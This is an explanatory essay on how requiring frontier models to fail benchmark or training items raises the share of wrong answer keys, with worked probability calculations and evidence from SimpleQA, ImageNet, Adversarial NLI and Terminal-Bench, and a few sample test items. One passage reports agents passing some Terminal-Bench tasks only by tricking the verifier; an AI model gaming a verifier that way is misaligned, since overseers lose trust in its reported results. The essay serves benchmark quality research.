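# Requiring tasks that frontier models fail, and how this selects for wrong answer keys

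## What does it mean to require that a model fail a task, and why is it done?

An AI benchmark is a collection of questions or tasks with known answers, used to measure what a model can do. Many people who build benchmarks accept a new question only if current models get it wrong, because a question that every model already answers correctly is too easy to be useful. Some people who collect tasks for training models have a similar requirement. But a model can also be marked wrong because the official answer is mistaken, or because the author left out something a solver needs. If failure is the only test, these flawed questions are accepted along with the hard ones.

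### Items, authors and graders

The basic unit is the item, which is one question or task together with its answer key and grader. The answer key is whatever the item's author supplied as correct. It may be a date for a history question, is usually a set of automatic tests for a programming task, and can be a rubric (a list of things that earn points) for an open-ended problem. The grader compares the model's answer with the key. It can be a few lines of code that look for an exact match, or another language model. In OpenAI's benchmark FrontierScience, scientists wrote a ten-point rubric for each research problem, GPT-5 awards the points, and seven points count as a success (Wang, Lin and colleagues, *FrontierScience*, 2026).

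Tasks for agents (models that work on a computer over many steps) have more parts: an instruction, a set of files, a software environment, the author's reference solution, and a verifier, the program that checks the result. Any of these can be broken.

An author writes the item and a reviewer checks it. Researchers can then use it to measure a model, or developers can use it to train one. Much of that training is now reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts an item many times and the training procedure rewards the attempts that pass an automatic check against the key.

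The failure requirement means that an item is accepted, or earns its author money, only if one or more named models get it wrong. The rule's effect depends heavily on which models are used, how many attempts they get, and whether one wrong answer is enough. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, had a mild version. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had their question writers look at answers from four OpenAI models. Writers could keep a question if at least one of the four answers was wrong. Otherwise, they had to write a new one.

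Requiring at least one wrong answer out of four is a mild condition. If each answer has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, so even this fairly easy question would probably be accepted. If OpenAI had required all four answers to be wrong, the chance would have been 0.2⁴, or one in 625. The choice of models also matters. For most of the collection, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4, but towards the end Wei and colleagues replaced one of them with the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the questions a little easier.

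### Where the requirement comes in

The most direct method is to show question writers a live model's answer as they work, so they can revise until the model fails. Researchers call this a model in the loop. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used it to collect questions about passages of text. A crowd worker read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. The model then answered too, and a program scored the word overlap between the two answers. If the score was above 40%, the model's answer counted as correct and the worker tried again. Workers earned two dollars for a batch of up to five questions that the model failed. They beat the weakest of the three models 59.4% of the time and the strongest 44.0% of the time.

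*Adversarial NLI* (2019) had the same basic design. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned it into a web platform where people try to fool a model and other people then check the examples.

Other projects run the check at the door. For Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written academic questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested every question against several leading models before submission, and only those that the models failed went on to human reviewers. (For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing.)

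Builders can also write or generate a whole collection first, then run a model over it and discard the questions that are easy for the model. Bartolo and colleagues' examples are SWAG and HellaSWAG, two sets of multiple-choice questions about how an everyday situation continues. Their paper distinguishes this method from testing questions against a model while people write them, and I think the distinction is useful to anyone worried about errors.

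Filtering existing tasks by whether a model fails them can only select for faults the tasks already have. An author who tests each draft against a model can keep revising until the model fails, which may make the problem harder or may just make its wording vaguer.

For training tasks, the requirement can be a range of acceptable pass rates, where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that the grader accepts. For example, a buyer might want tasks that the model solves in one to six of eight attempts. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, an undated guide for people who write coding tasks, doesn't specify a pass rate. Abundant AI wants tasks that are "difficult for the models to solve" and suggests using large codebases, rare programming languages and very recent software. It also bans near-copies of benchmark problems as train-test leakage, which suggests that the tasks are meant for training.

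### Recent rules

FrontierScience has the bluntest recent wording of this requirement. Wang and colleagues tested draft questions on OpenAI's internal models, and for the olympiad-style questions, "if the model answered correctly, the question was considered invalid and required an update." This applied even to sound questions. For the research problems, if a model scored high on the rubric, the writer had to discard the problem or change it significantly. Wang and colleagues also had at least one independent expert review every olympiad question and at least two review every research problem, and they dropped a question if writer and reviewer could not agree.

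In its announcement *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), OpenAI says it discarded tasks that its own models solved, so it expects the benchmark to be somewhat biased against those models compared with other companies' models.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal, has a looser rule. In the call for tasks for version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team asks for work "well beyond the current frontier of model ability" and aims for 100 tasks of which the best models solve at most 30%. That ceiling applies to the whole set, so a task that models sometimes solve does no harm. (The first release had 74 tasks, and Terminal-Bench put the best models at about 34%.)

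Individual tasks still had to be hard. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) reviewed 555 proposals that the maintainers closed without accepting, and the most common reason was that the task was not hard enough.

Abundant AI and the Terminal-Bench team both require tasks to be valid as well as difficult. Abundant AI checks automatically that the author's reference solution passes the tests and that an empty solution fails them. These checks catch tasks that are impossible to pass or that can be passed without doing any work. They don't catch a mistake shared by the reference solution and the tests.

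### Why anyone wants this

A benchmark saturates when the best models solve nearly all of its tasks. Their scores then bunch up at the top, and researchers can no longer tell the models apart. Saturation used to take decades and now takes a year or two. Kiela and colleagues cite GLUE, a set of language tasks that its creators thought were beyond the methods of 2018, but that models saturated within a year. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA, a set of science questions written by experts, in November 2023, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Scale AI, a data company that contributed to Terminal-Bench 3.0, gives the same reason for the new version, noting that models were already solving around half of version 2.0, sooner than expected.

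Questions selected because current models fail them don't stay hard for long. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the FrontierScience olympiad questions in the paper that introduced them, even though the authors had sent back every question that the internal models they tried got right.

Saturation is a good reason to make a benchmark hard, but a weaker reason to require that the best models fail every item. A benchmark on which the best model solves a third of the tasks still leaves plenty of room for improvement, and weaker models get a range of lower scores. If a benchmark includes only tasks the best models fail, those models all start near zero, and at first the benchmark separates them about as badly as a saturated one does.

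The other reason comes from training. In widely used forms of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the algorithm takes several attempts at the same item and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, earning 1 for each correct one and 0 for each incorrect one. If six succeed, the average is 0.75, so the successes are 0.25 above it and the failures 0.75 below, and training can favour whatever the successes did. If all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so the item contributes nothing to training and developers who paid for it have wasted their money.

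The same sum is zero when all eight attempts fail, so this kind of training shouldn't require the model to fail every time. The useful items are those the model sometimes solves, which is why a sensible pass-rate band has a minimum as well as a maximum.

In both cases people want difficulty, and they use model failure as a stand-in because it is easy to observe. Running a model on a draft takes minutes, while an expert's opinion on whether a problem is deep costs money. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), a guide by a Terminal-Bench contributor who also co-wrote the study of that benchmark's rejected proposals, calls model failure the naive definition of a hard task. Bercovich objects that a task writer can also make a model fail by making the task tricky or leaving something unstated.

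### Three ways to get a question wrong

A grader can mark a model's answer wrong for three reasons. The hoped-for reason is that the model made an error on a valid item, meaning one that is well posed and has a correct key. The second is that the item is faulty because its key is wrong, its wording is ambiguous, an assumption is missing or a premise is false. The third is grader error, where the item and key are fine but the grader rejects a correct answer, perhaps because it had an unexpected form.

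SimpleQA offers a rare look at all three, with a person in the model's place. After two people had independently agreed on every answer, Wei and colleagues drew 1,000 questions at random and had a third person answer them. The automatic grader marked 56 of the answers as wrong, and the researchers went through these by hand:

| What lay behind the "wrong" answer | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| The grader had rejected a correct answer | 15 |
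| The person had made a mistake, such as giving only the year when the question asked for month and year | 13 |
| The question or its key had a real problem | 28 |

Some of the 28 questions were ambiguous, such as one that didn't specify driving or flying distance, and for others reputable sources disagreed. One asked about an exhibition of John Lennon's Rolls-Royce that had happened in two different years. By this count only about 3% of the benchmark is faulty, which is respectable. But of the 56 answers marked wrong, half came from faulty questions, and fewer than a quarter were the solver's own fault. If someone had kept only those 56 questions as "the hard ones", most of the set would not have been hard questions.

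The solver there was a careful person with access to sources, and a weaker solver would have made more mistakes of their own, so the proportions don't carry over directly to models. But models' failures are also hard to interpret. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues faced this problem with the 125 Terminal-Bench tasks in their archive that no agent had honestly passed. They checked whether each task author's reference solution worked, whether the computing environment had failed, and whether agents could pass only by tricking the verifier. After these checks, 78 of the 125 tasks remained candidates for real difficulty.

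For 14 of the rest, the reference solution failed. For 8, problems with the environment caused at least half of the failures. Agents could pass 4 only by a trick, and for 21 there wasn't enough evidence to tell. Even the 78 are provisional, since the archive holds only one run of the reference solution for 53 of them.

A pass rate above zero doesn't show whether a task is hard or flawed either. Among the rejected proposals, those with ambiguous or incomplete instructions had an average pass rate of 17%, and those with broken or unstable setups had 18%. Genuinely hard tasks have pass rates in the same range. The categories are rough, because a language model assigned the reasons for rejection from the review threads.

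A pass rate of 0% doesn't show why agents failed a task. Agents attempted one task, iron-codex, 33 times without passing. The reference solution worked, the environment was mostly fine, and a typical failed attempt used about 275,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models write). Agents also failed all 18 attempts at another task, pipeline-tied-weights, because the infrastructure failed each time before they could do any substantive work. Both tasks satisfy a requirement that models fail equally well.

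## Why does keeping only what models fail raise the share of wrong answer keys?

Suppose a benchmark receives 1,000 questions and accepts only the ones a model gets wrong. Fifty have a wrong answer key and the other 950 are valid. The model answers 90% of the valid questions correctly, so it fails 95 of them. It also fails the 50 with wrong keys, because the true answer doesn't match the key. The benchmark therefore accepts 145 questions, and the share with wrong keys rises from 5% of submissions to 34.5% of accepted questions.

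Nobody made a new mistake along the way. The requirement removed 855 good questions and none of the bad ones.

### The general formula

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, covers the general case. Let e be the base error rate, which is the share of faulty items among everything authors submit. Let a be the model's accuracy on valid items, and let q be the chance that its answer to a faulty item happens to match the key. A submission is then both faulty and accepted with probability e(1 − q), and both valid and accepted with probability (1 − e)(1 − a). So the faulty share among accepted items is

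e(1 − q) / [e(1 − q) + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

With 1,000 submissions, e = 5% and q = 0, this gives:

| Model's accuracy on valid items | Valid items accepted | Faulty items accepted | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34.5% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84.0% |

Items with wrong answer keys pass the filter at the same rate however good the model is, but fewer valid items pass as the model improves. The two groups are the same size when accuracy reaches about 94.7%.

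In the example, the odds that a submission is faulty start at 1 to 19. Requiring failure multiplies them by (1 − q)/(1 − a). With q = 0, this factor is 2 for the model at 50%, 10 for the one at 90% and 100 for the one at 99%. Each time developers halve a model's error rate on valid items, the odds that a kept submission is faulty double, even if authors are as careful as before.

Benchmarks usually have a target size, which makes the problem worse in practice. To collect 1,000 accepted items, builders need about 1,900 submissions when the model's accuracy is 50% and about 16,800 when it is 99%. If they keep collecting until they reach the target at 99% accuracy, about 840 of the 1,000 items are faulty.

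The accuracy in the formula is the model's accuracy on the questions authors submit, which can be far lower than its score on an older benchmark. If authors write questions so hard that the model gets only 30% of the valid ones right, the faulty share rises from 5% to just 7%. In that case the requirement does little harm but also little good, since 70% of the valid questions were already hard enough.

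Grader error adds another group of unwanted items. Suppose the grader rejects 1% of correct answers and the model is again 99% accurate. Of the 950 valid items, the model misses 9.5, and the grader wrongly rejects its correct answers on another 9.4. Adding the 50 faulty items gives about 69 accepted items, and only 14% of them are valid questions that the model got wrong.

### A direct test on images

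Checking the formula against real data requires a dataset whose wrong labels are already known. ImageNet, a large set of photographs with one label each, is suitable because two groups of researchers have had people relabel its 50,000 validation images. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran hundreds of failure filters on these images and used the relabeling to count the wrong labels that each filter let through.

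According to the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among images that one standard classifier misses, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group miss, excluding a few with no clear verdict. The older relabelling shows the same pattern, with 15.7% wrong in the whole set and 69% under the strictest filter, although the two relabellings disagree on 14% of images.

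Another 26% of the surviving images are correctly labelled but show several objects, which isn't what a benchmark builder would hope for either. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no classifier names anything in the picture.

Guo gives a shorter form of this relationship that doesn't require the model's accuracy on valid items. The faulty share among survivors equals the base error rate times the share of faulty items that survive, divided by the share of all items that survive. In the worked example, that is 5% × 1 / 14.5%, or 34.5% again. Builders know what share of submissions their filter accepts, so they need only a rough guess at the base error rate to get an upper estimate.

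The data also show that q = 0 is too pessimistic for images. A typical classifier disagreed with about half of the wrong labels (a median of 53%) and agreed with the rest, which puts q near 0.5. With 66 classifiers, Guo's counts imply that about 21% of the wrongly labelled images survive, against 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. A strict filter therefore removes wrong labels too, but much more slowly than correct ones.

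### Requiring several models to fail

Many benchmarks require several models to fail, as Humanity's Last Exam did. If three models each answer 50% of valid items correctly and their errors are independent, all three fail one valid item in eight. Of the 1,000 submissions, about 119 valid items and all 50 faulty ones survive, so 29.6% of the surviving items are faulty. A single model with 87.5% accuracy would have the same effect.

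If the three models are each 90% accurate, the same calculation gives 98%. That number isn't believable, because models don't fail independently. Some questions are hard for all of them, and they share much of their training data. If the three 50% models all fail exactly the same valid items, the second and third remove no more of them, and the faulty share stays at 9.5%. Real panels fall between complete overlap and independence, so adding models raises the faulty share less than the independent calculation suggests.

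Correlation has the opposite effect on wrong keys that models sometimes match. If the models are independent, each extra model adds another chance that one of them will match a wrong key and the item will be thrown out. If the models all match the same wrong keys, adding models removes no more of them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar language models' errors are. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random picks. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. The formula uses a slightly different number, which is how often two models miss the same question, whichever wrong answers they give. But the results are still good evidence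 against treating three leading models as independent checks.

Some of that agreement may come from wrong keys. If a key is wrong and two good models both give the correct answer, the leaderboard records a shared error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found cases of this in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions. On 160 of them, all 37 models in the data were marked wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models picked the same "wrong" option, and in six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

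Bradley calls these cases exceptional and writes that the labelled answer is usually correct and unique, but he doesn't describe checking the other 153 questions. The models' answers to many of those were more scattered, which is weaker evidence of a wrong key.

If no classifier ever agreed with a wrong label, every mislabeled image would survive the filter, so halving the number of surviving images would double the share of wrong labels among them. The increase was smaller for Guo's images. Each halving multiplied the share by 1.34 when Guo made the filter stricter by adding classifiers, and by 1.49 when he instead required one classifier to fail on more croppings of the same picture. These increases compound, because a strict filter halves the set many times.

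### Ambiguous questions and repeated attempts

Ambiguous questions need a separate calculation because a model sometimes reads them as the author intended. Suppose that, of 1,000 submissions, 50 have wrong keys, 100 are ambiguous and 850 are valid, and that the model answers half of the ambiguous questions as intended. If it also answers 90% of the valid questions correctly, it fails 85 of them, along with 50 ambiguous questions and all 50 with wrong keys. The share of valid questions therefore falls from 85% of submissions to 46% of the questions the benchmark accepts.

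If the model picks the unintended reading half the time, independently on each attempt, a rule requiring four failures out of four keeps only one ambiguous question in 16. A rule requiring at least one failure in four, which was roughly SimpleQA's, keeps 15 in 16. The strict rule therefore collects wrong keys, while the lenient one lets in most ambiguous questions, along with many more valid ones. If the model takes the same unintended reading every time, an ambiguous question survives even the strict rule, as a question with a wrong key does.

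Some evidence comes from VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures that has ten human answers to each question and uses the most common one as the key. Guo called a key disputed if fewer than half of the ten people gave it, which was true of 19% of the 50,000 questions he sampled. The share was typically 44% among questions that one model failed, 59% among those that three models failed, and 66% among those that all six failed. A disputed key isn't necessarily wrong, but a question is a poor test of a model if most people don't give the official answer.

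Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models, one at a time, to filter easy examples out of existing language datasets. On two datasets where five people had labelled each example, filtering with a stronger model left examples on which those people agreed less. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, because agreement rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

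Authors who work with a model in the loop can try several drafts. If every draft is a fresh question with the same 5% chance of a fault, retrying doesn't change the faulty share among accepted items, which stays at 34.5% for a model with 90% accuracy. But retrying makes an author more likely to hand in a faulty item. With a single draft and no filter, this happens 5% of the time. With the filter and ten tries, an author gets a draft accepted in 79% of all cases and hands in a faulty one in 27% of all cases.

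Question writers often revise the same question instead of starting again, which probably raises the rate of faults. If 15% of revised drafts were faulty, 64% of the accepted ones would be. Writers also revise more when the models are stronger. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), for example, writers averaged 3.4 tries in the first round and 6.4 in the second, though a higher limit on tries may explain part of the rise.

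Resubmitting a question unchanged works like SimpleQA's lenient rule, because one failure in several runs is enough for the question to be kept. A model that answers a valid question correctly 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. The benchmark therefore admits more valid questions, which lowers the share with wrong answer keys, but the questions it adds are easy.

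### What reviewers would have to catch

Most projects have people check the questions that models fail, which can in principle bring the share of faulty items back down to the base error rate. If reviewers keep every valid item and miss a share m of the faulty ones, this requires m to be at most (1 − a)/(1 − q), where a is the model's accuracy on valid items and q is the share of wrong keys it matches. With q = 0, reviewers can miss half of the faulty items when the model is 50% accurate, 10% when it is 90% accurate, and only 1% when it is 99% accurate. If the model matches half of the wrong keys, the 1% limit rises to 2%.

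This only restores the share of faulty items that the submissions had before anyone checked them. If reviewers also reject some valid items, which is likely when the items look strange or very difficult, they have to catch even more of the faulty ones. A team that wrongly rejects a fifth of the valid items can miss at most 0.8% of the faulty ones.

Guo had one volunteer judge 30 images whose correct labels were already known. The volunteer accepted 4 of 14 wrong labels and rejected no correct ones. The sample is tiny, and checking a photograph isn't much like checking a physics derivation. Still, if a reviewer missed 29% of wrong answer keys, 5% of submissions had wrong keys and the model was 99% accurate, 60% of the items left after review would have wrong keys. If the same reviewer checked the same submissions without the requirement that the model fail, the share would be 1.5%.

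A second reviewer with the same miss rate cuts the share of wrong keys from 60% to 30%, and it takes four to get below the 1% limit. This holds only if the reviewers miss different faults, and two experts from the same field may well overlook the same unstated assumption.

Careful selection has kept the share of wrong keys from rising in some cases. To build ImageNet-A, people took photographs that a classifier got wrong and kept clear pictures of single objects. The volunteer marked 60 of 200 ImageNet-A images unclear and found wrong labels on 10% of the rest, about the same share as in ImageNet. In AdVQA, a set of picture questions that fooled models, 10.5% of keys are disputed, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2. Guo had expected the reverse, and suggests that AdVQA's share is lower because its builders removed questions that annotators judged invalid.

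### When the formula overstates the problem

The requirement removes a faulty item when the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the model matches wrong keys as often as it answers valid items correctly (q = a), faulty and valid items survive at the same rate, and the share of wrong keys doesn't change. If q is higher than a, the share falls.

Models sometimes give the same wrong answer as the key. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) compared reward models, which are trained to score other models' answers, on benchmark items that their method had flagged as mislabelled. Most reward models agreed with the suspect key 38% of the time, but one agreed 78% of the time. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers had tuned it too closely to them, but they can't tell which. If 5% of all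 keys were wrong and a model answered 90% of the valid items correctly, about 25% of the items it failed would have wrong keys if it matched wrong keys 38% of the time, and about 10% would if it matched them 78% of the time.

Larger models may also be more likely to reproduce wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found this among image classifiers, which had learned the systematic mistakes in the labels. A language model could similarly learn a wrong key by training on the source the author copied it from. Then q would rise as models improve, and the faulty share would grow more slowly than in the table above.

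Multiple choice also raises q, the chance that a model's answer matches a wrong key. A model writing a free answer is unlikely to do so by accident. But when it must choose from four options and none is right, a random choice matches the key a quarter of the time. With q = 25%, the faulty share at 90% accuracy is 28% instead of 34.5%. The effect is smaller when the true answer is among the options, because a good model will usually pick it.

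Limiting the possible answers can also make a filter look stricter than it is. Guo imitated ImageNet-A's filter on ImageNet's own images, letting the classifier choose among 200 classes instead of 1,000. The filter kept only 2.3% of the images. Based on the trend from his other filters, 60.4% of these would have wrong labels, but the measured share was 24.1%. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the filter kept three times as many images, and a similar share, 28%, had wrong labels.

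The base error rate also varies a lot. Northcutt and colleagues estimated it for ten widely used test sets, and their estimates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.12% for a collection of quick drawings. With q = 0 and 90% accuracy, those rates would give faulty shares of 1.5% and 53%. The base error rate is presumably higher in fields where solutions are long and hard to check than in fields where anyone can look up the answer.

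Even when few labels are wrong, they can make up a large share of the items that nearly perfect models fail. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, only 0.8% of the labels disagree with most people's judgement, but the best classifiers miss hardly any of the correctly labelled pictures. When Guo kept only the pictures that every classifier in a strong group missed, about half of them had wrong labels (7 of 13 in one case). The share of wrong labels among the failures depends on how the rate of wrong labels compares with the rate at which the model makes its own mistakes.

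### Finding label errors the same way

Researchers looking for wrong labels select examples in almost the same way as the failure requirement. They run a good model over a dataset, pull out the examples where it disagrees with the label, and have people check them.

Northcutt and colleagues used a method called confident learning. They ran a model on examples it hadn't been trained on, and ranked each example by how much probability the model gave to the official label compared with the most probable other label. According to *Confident Learning* (2019), the method depends on the order of these probabilities, which don't have to be accurate. Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged example.

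For ImageNet, the method flagged 5,440 images, and workers confirmed that 2,916 of them (54%) had wrong labels. The study's estimate of the error rate for the whole set was about 6%, though the true rate is higher because workers checked only flagged images. On average across the ten datasets, 51% of the flagged labels that workers checked were wrong.

Filtering by failure finds wrong labels about as well as ranking by label probability. Guo ranked ImageNet's images by the average probability the 66 classifiers gave to the label, and took as many from the bottom as had survived the strictest failure filter. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, compared with 61% of the images that survived the filter, and the two sets shared 77% of their images. A benchmark builder who keeps only what every model fails therefore keeps much the same items that someone looking for label errors would flag for correction.

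Land and Bikel's version for language models uses 114 models of very different strength and nearly 21,000 items. It treats an item's key as suspect if stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to agree with it. GPT-5.4, drawing on several strong models' opinions, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled, though this check is not fully independent. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%.

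Disagreement doesn't prove that a key is wrong. Land and Bikel point out that a valid question with a tempting wrong option can produce the same pattern, because weak models guess and strong ones all choose that option. They flag items for people to review and don't correct any keys automatically.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) proposes cleaning training data by deleting the examples where a model confidently disagrees with the label, or by changing their labels to the model's answer. A buyer who pays only for tasks that a strong model fails is paying for many of the examples that this procedure would delete or relabel.

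## What did Adversarial NLI and Dynabench find when people checked the examples that fooled a model?

Adversarial NLI counted how often a model disagreed with the people who wrote the questions, then had other people judge which answer was right. These judges confirmed only about half of the model's apparent errors. They confirmed a smaller share of the errors from stronger models, as the formula in the previous section predicts.

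In natural language inference (NLI), a solver reads a short text, called the context, and a second sentence, called the hypothesis, and decides whether the context makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). One context in the dataset explains that people use melee weapons in hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The right label is contradiction, but the model chose entailment.

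### How the collection worked

Nie and colleagues hired crowd workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each writer received a context and a target label, and had to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. After each attempt, the writer saw the model's probability for each of the three labels. If the model predicted the target label, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Once the model predicted a different label, the writer explained why they thought it had failed, and the task ended.

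At that point, we know only that the writer and the model disagree, so Nie and colleagues had two other workers label the pair. If both chose the writer's label, the example counted as a confirmed model error. If only one did, a third worker broke the tie. This happened with the melee example, where one verifier chose contradiction and the other chose neutral. If two verifiers agreed on a different label from the writer's, they could overrule the writer, and the example went only into the training data. If no verifiers agreed, the researchers discarded the example.

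Writers earned a bonus only for errors that the verifiers confirmed, so a writer who fooled the model with a mislabelled hypothesis got only the standard rate. This is a better incentive than paying a bonus for every failure.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a new model on older datasets and the data collected so far, then started again with new contexts. The first round used BERT, a language model from 2018. The next two used several copies of RoBERTa, a stronger successor, that differed only in their random starting points. The system picked one copy at random for each turn so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. The contexts came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds, and the third added news, fiction, transcripts of court cases and debates, and how-to articles.

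### What the verifiers didn't confirm

The first two columns of figures below come from Nie and colleagues, and the other two follow from those by subtraction and division. The first three are percentages of the hypotheses writers submitted.

| Round | Model disagreed with writer | Verifiers confirmed the error | Not confirmed | Unconfirmed share of apparent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 11.35% | 38% |
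| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 8.52% | 51% |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 8.87% | 51% |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 14.79% | 6.92% | 7.87% | 53% |
| All rounds | 18.54% | 9.52% | 9.02% | 49% |

Between the first round and the second, confirmed errors fell from about 18 to 8 per 100 submissions, while unconfirmed ones fell only from about 11 to 9. The model was stronger by then, but writers' tries and pay also increased between rounds, and the third round's texts were more varied. The Wikipedia examples give the fairest comparison across all three rounds because their source stayed the same. On those, confirmed errors fell by 62% and unconfirmed ones by 31%.

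An unconfirmed example doesn't necessarily have a wrong label. The verifiers were also crowd workers, and a hypothesis subtle enough to fool a model can fool a person in a hurry. If later hypotheses were harder, some of the rise in the unconfirmed share from 38% to 51% could come from verifiers rejecting correct labels. Verifiers agreed with the writer's label slightly less often in the third round (83.9%) than in the first (86.1%), which hints at this.

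SNLI, an older NLI dataset written without a model in the loop, offers a rough baseline. Nie and colleagues report that people checking its examples agreed with the author's label 85.8% of the time. If each checker agreed with that probability, independently of the others, Adversarial NLI's procedure would fail to confirm about 5.5% of ordinary examples. If the checkers all disagreed with the label on the same examples, it would fail to confirm about 14%.

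The 9 to 11 unconfirmed examples per 100 submissions fall within that range, so the writers may not have been unusually careless. If they produced disputed labels at about the ordinary rate, and the model disagreed with most of those labels, the results would be much like those in the table.

This comparison can only be rough, because the verifiers never saw the examples that the model got right. Some of those must have wrong labels that the model happened to match. Without a count of them, nobody can work out the base error rate or how often the model agreed with a wrong label. It also means that only the writer checked the labels on most of the 162,865 training examples. The development and test sets contain only examples where verifiers confirmed that the model was wrong.

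### What got past the verifiers

Checking worked fairly well. Nie and colleagues had a language expert review 500 confirmed examples from each round, and the expert flagged 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable.

Some examples have debatable labels even though verifiers confirmed them. In one, a man called Greg fills in a survey and gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing. The hypothesis is that he gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing. The writer labeled this a contradiction, and both verifiers agreed. The model chose entailment, which is correct in strict logic because anyone who gave all of it also gave some of it. But in everyday English "some" often suggests "not all", and the writer and both verifiers read it that way.

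Another hypothesis is that the film *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The context mentions a film from 2004 and the 1978 original of the same name, so the writer chose entailment and the verifiers agreed. The label was correct in 2019 but out of date a year later, so a model that does the arithmetic correctly today will be marked wrong.

Writers seem to have found examples like these because they were looking for gaps between what a sentence strictly means and how people read it. Models do handle these gaps poorly, but the gaps are also where people disagree most about the right answer. More verifiers would help with careless labels, but they wouldn't resolve disagreements about what "some" means.

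Nie and colleagues also compared confirmed model errors with unverified examples as training data. The confirmed errors were much more useful, and in the later rounds a model trained on the unverified examples did no better than chance. The unverified examples in the dataset are ones the target model already got right, so the gap may be due to less informative examples rather than wrong labels.

### Dynabench and the verified error rate

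Kiela and colleagues launched Dynabench, their public platform for this procedure, with four tasks: NLI, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a review is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. The main measure for each task was the verified model error rate, which is the number of model errors that people confirmed divided by the number of examples submitted.

The advantage of this measure over the raw failure rate is that writers can't make a model look worse by submitting nonsense, which shouldn't pass the check. Nie and colleagues point out that a lower rate means a better model if the writers and texts stay equally good. That is hard to guarantee, since a new crowd of writers may be better or worse at fooling models. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to find many more errors than crowd workers did, and they warn against comparing rates across tasks.

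Dynabench reported verified error rates of 33.24% for NLI, 33.74% for questions about a passage, 35.00% for reviews and 43.90% for hate speech. The NLI rate doesn't fit the example counts. Dynabench counted 170,294 NLI examples over four rounds. About 169,000 of them came from Adversarial NLI's three rounds, which had a verified error rate of 9.52%. Even if every remaining example were a confirmed error, the overall rate would be only about 10%, so the 33.24% must describe a smaller set. It may be the fourth round alone, but Kiela and colleagues don't explain the figure.

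The verified rate alone also doesn't show how many apparent errors people rejected. If it is 33%, nearly every apparent failure could have been genuine, or the model could have seemed to fail on 66% of examples, half of which were bad. Adversarial NLI is useful because it reports the error rate both before and after verification, and both are needed to decide whether to trust a failure requirement.

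Kiela and colleagues put the average cost of writing and checking an Adversarial NLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, a later dataset of the same kind. They expected costs to keep rising as models improved, because writers would need more attempts to fool them. They argued that the data would still be a bargain if the resulting benchmarks lasted longer.

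### "Beat the AI" and questions that people can't answer

Adversarial NLI changed the texts, the pay and the model from round to round. *Beat the AI* is a cleaner comparison, because Bartolo and colleagues ran the same collection process three times, each time with a stronger model. They then asked at least three new people to answer each question in the validation and test sets. A question counted as answerable if at least one of their answers matched the writer's.

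| Model in the loop | Answerable questions | Human score on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (weakest) | 87.95% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 85.41% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa (strongest) | 82.63% | 73.7 |

The human score measures how many words one person's answer shares with the writer's, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both columns fall as the model gets stronger. The share of questions that nobody else could answer as the writer did rose from 12% to 17%, and Bartolo and colleagues removed those questions from the validation and test sets. They acknowledge that some were probably valid but too hard for the checkers.

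The rise from 12% to 17% is smaller than Adversarial NLI's rise from 38% to 51%, partly because the test was more lenient: one matching answer out of three was enough. The project also screened its writers by hand before they started and kept sampling their work afterwards. It removed workers whose success rate fell below 80% and discarded all their data.

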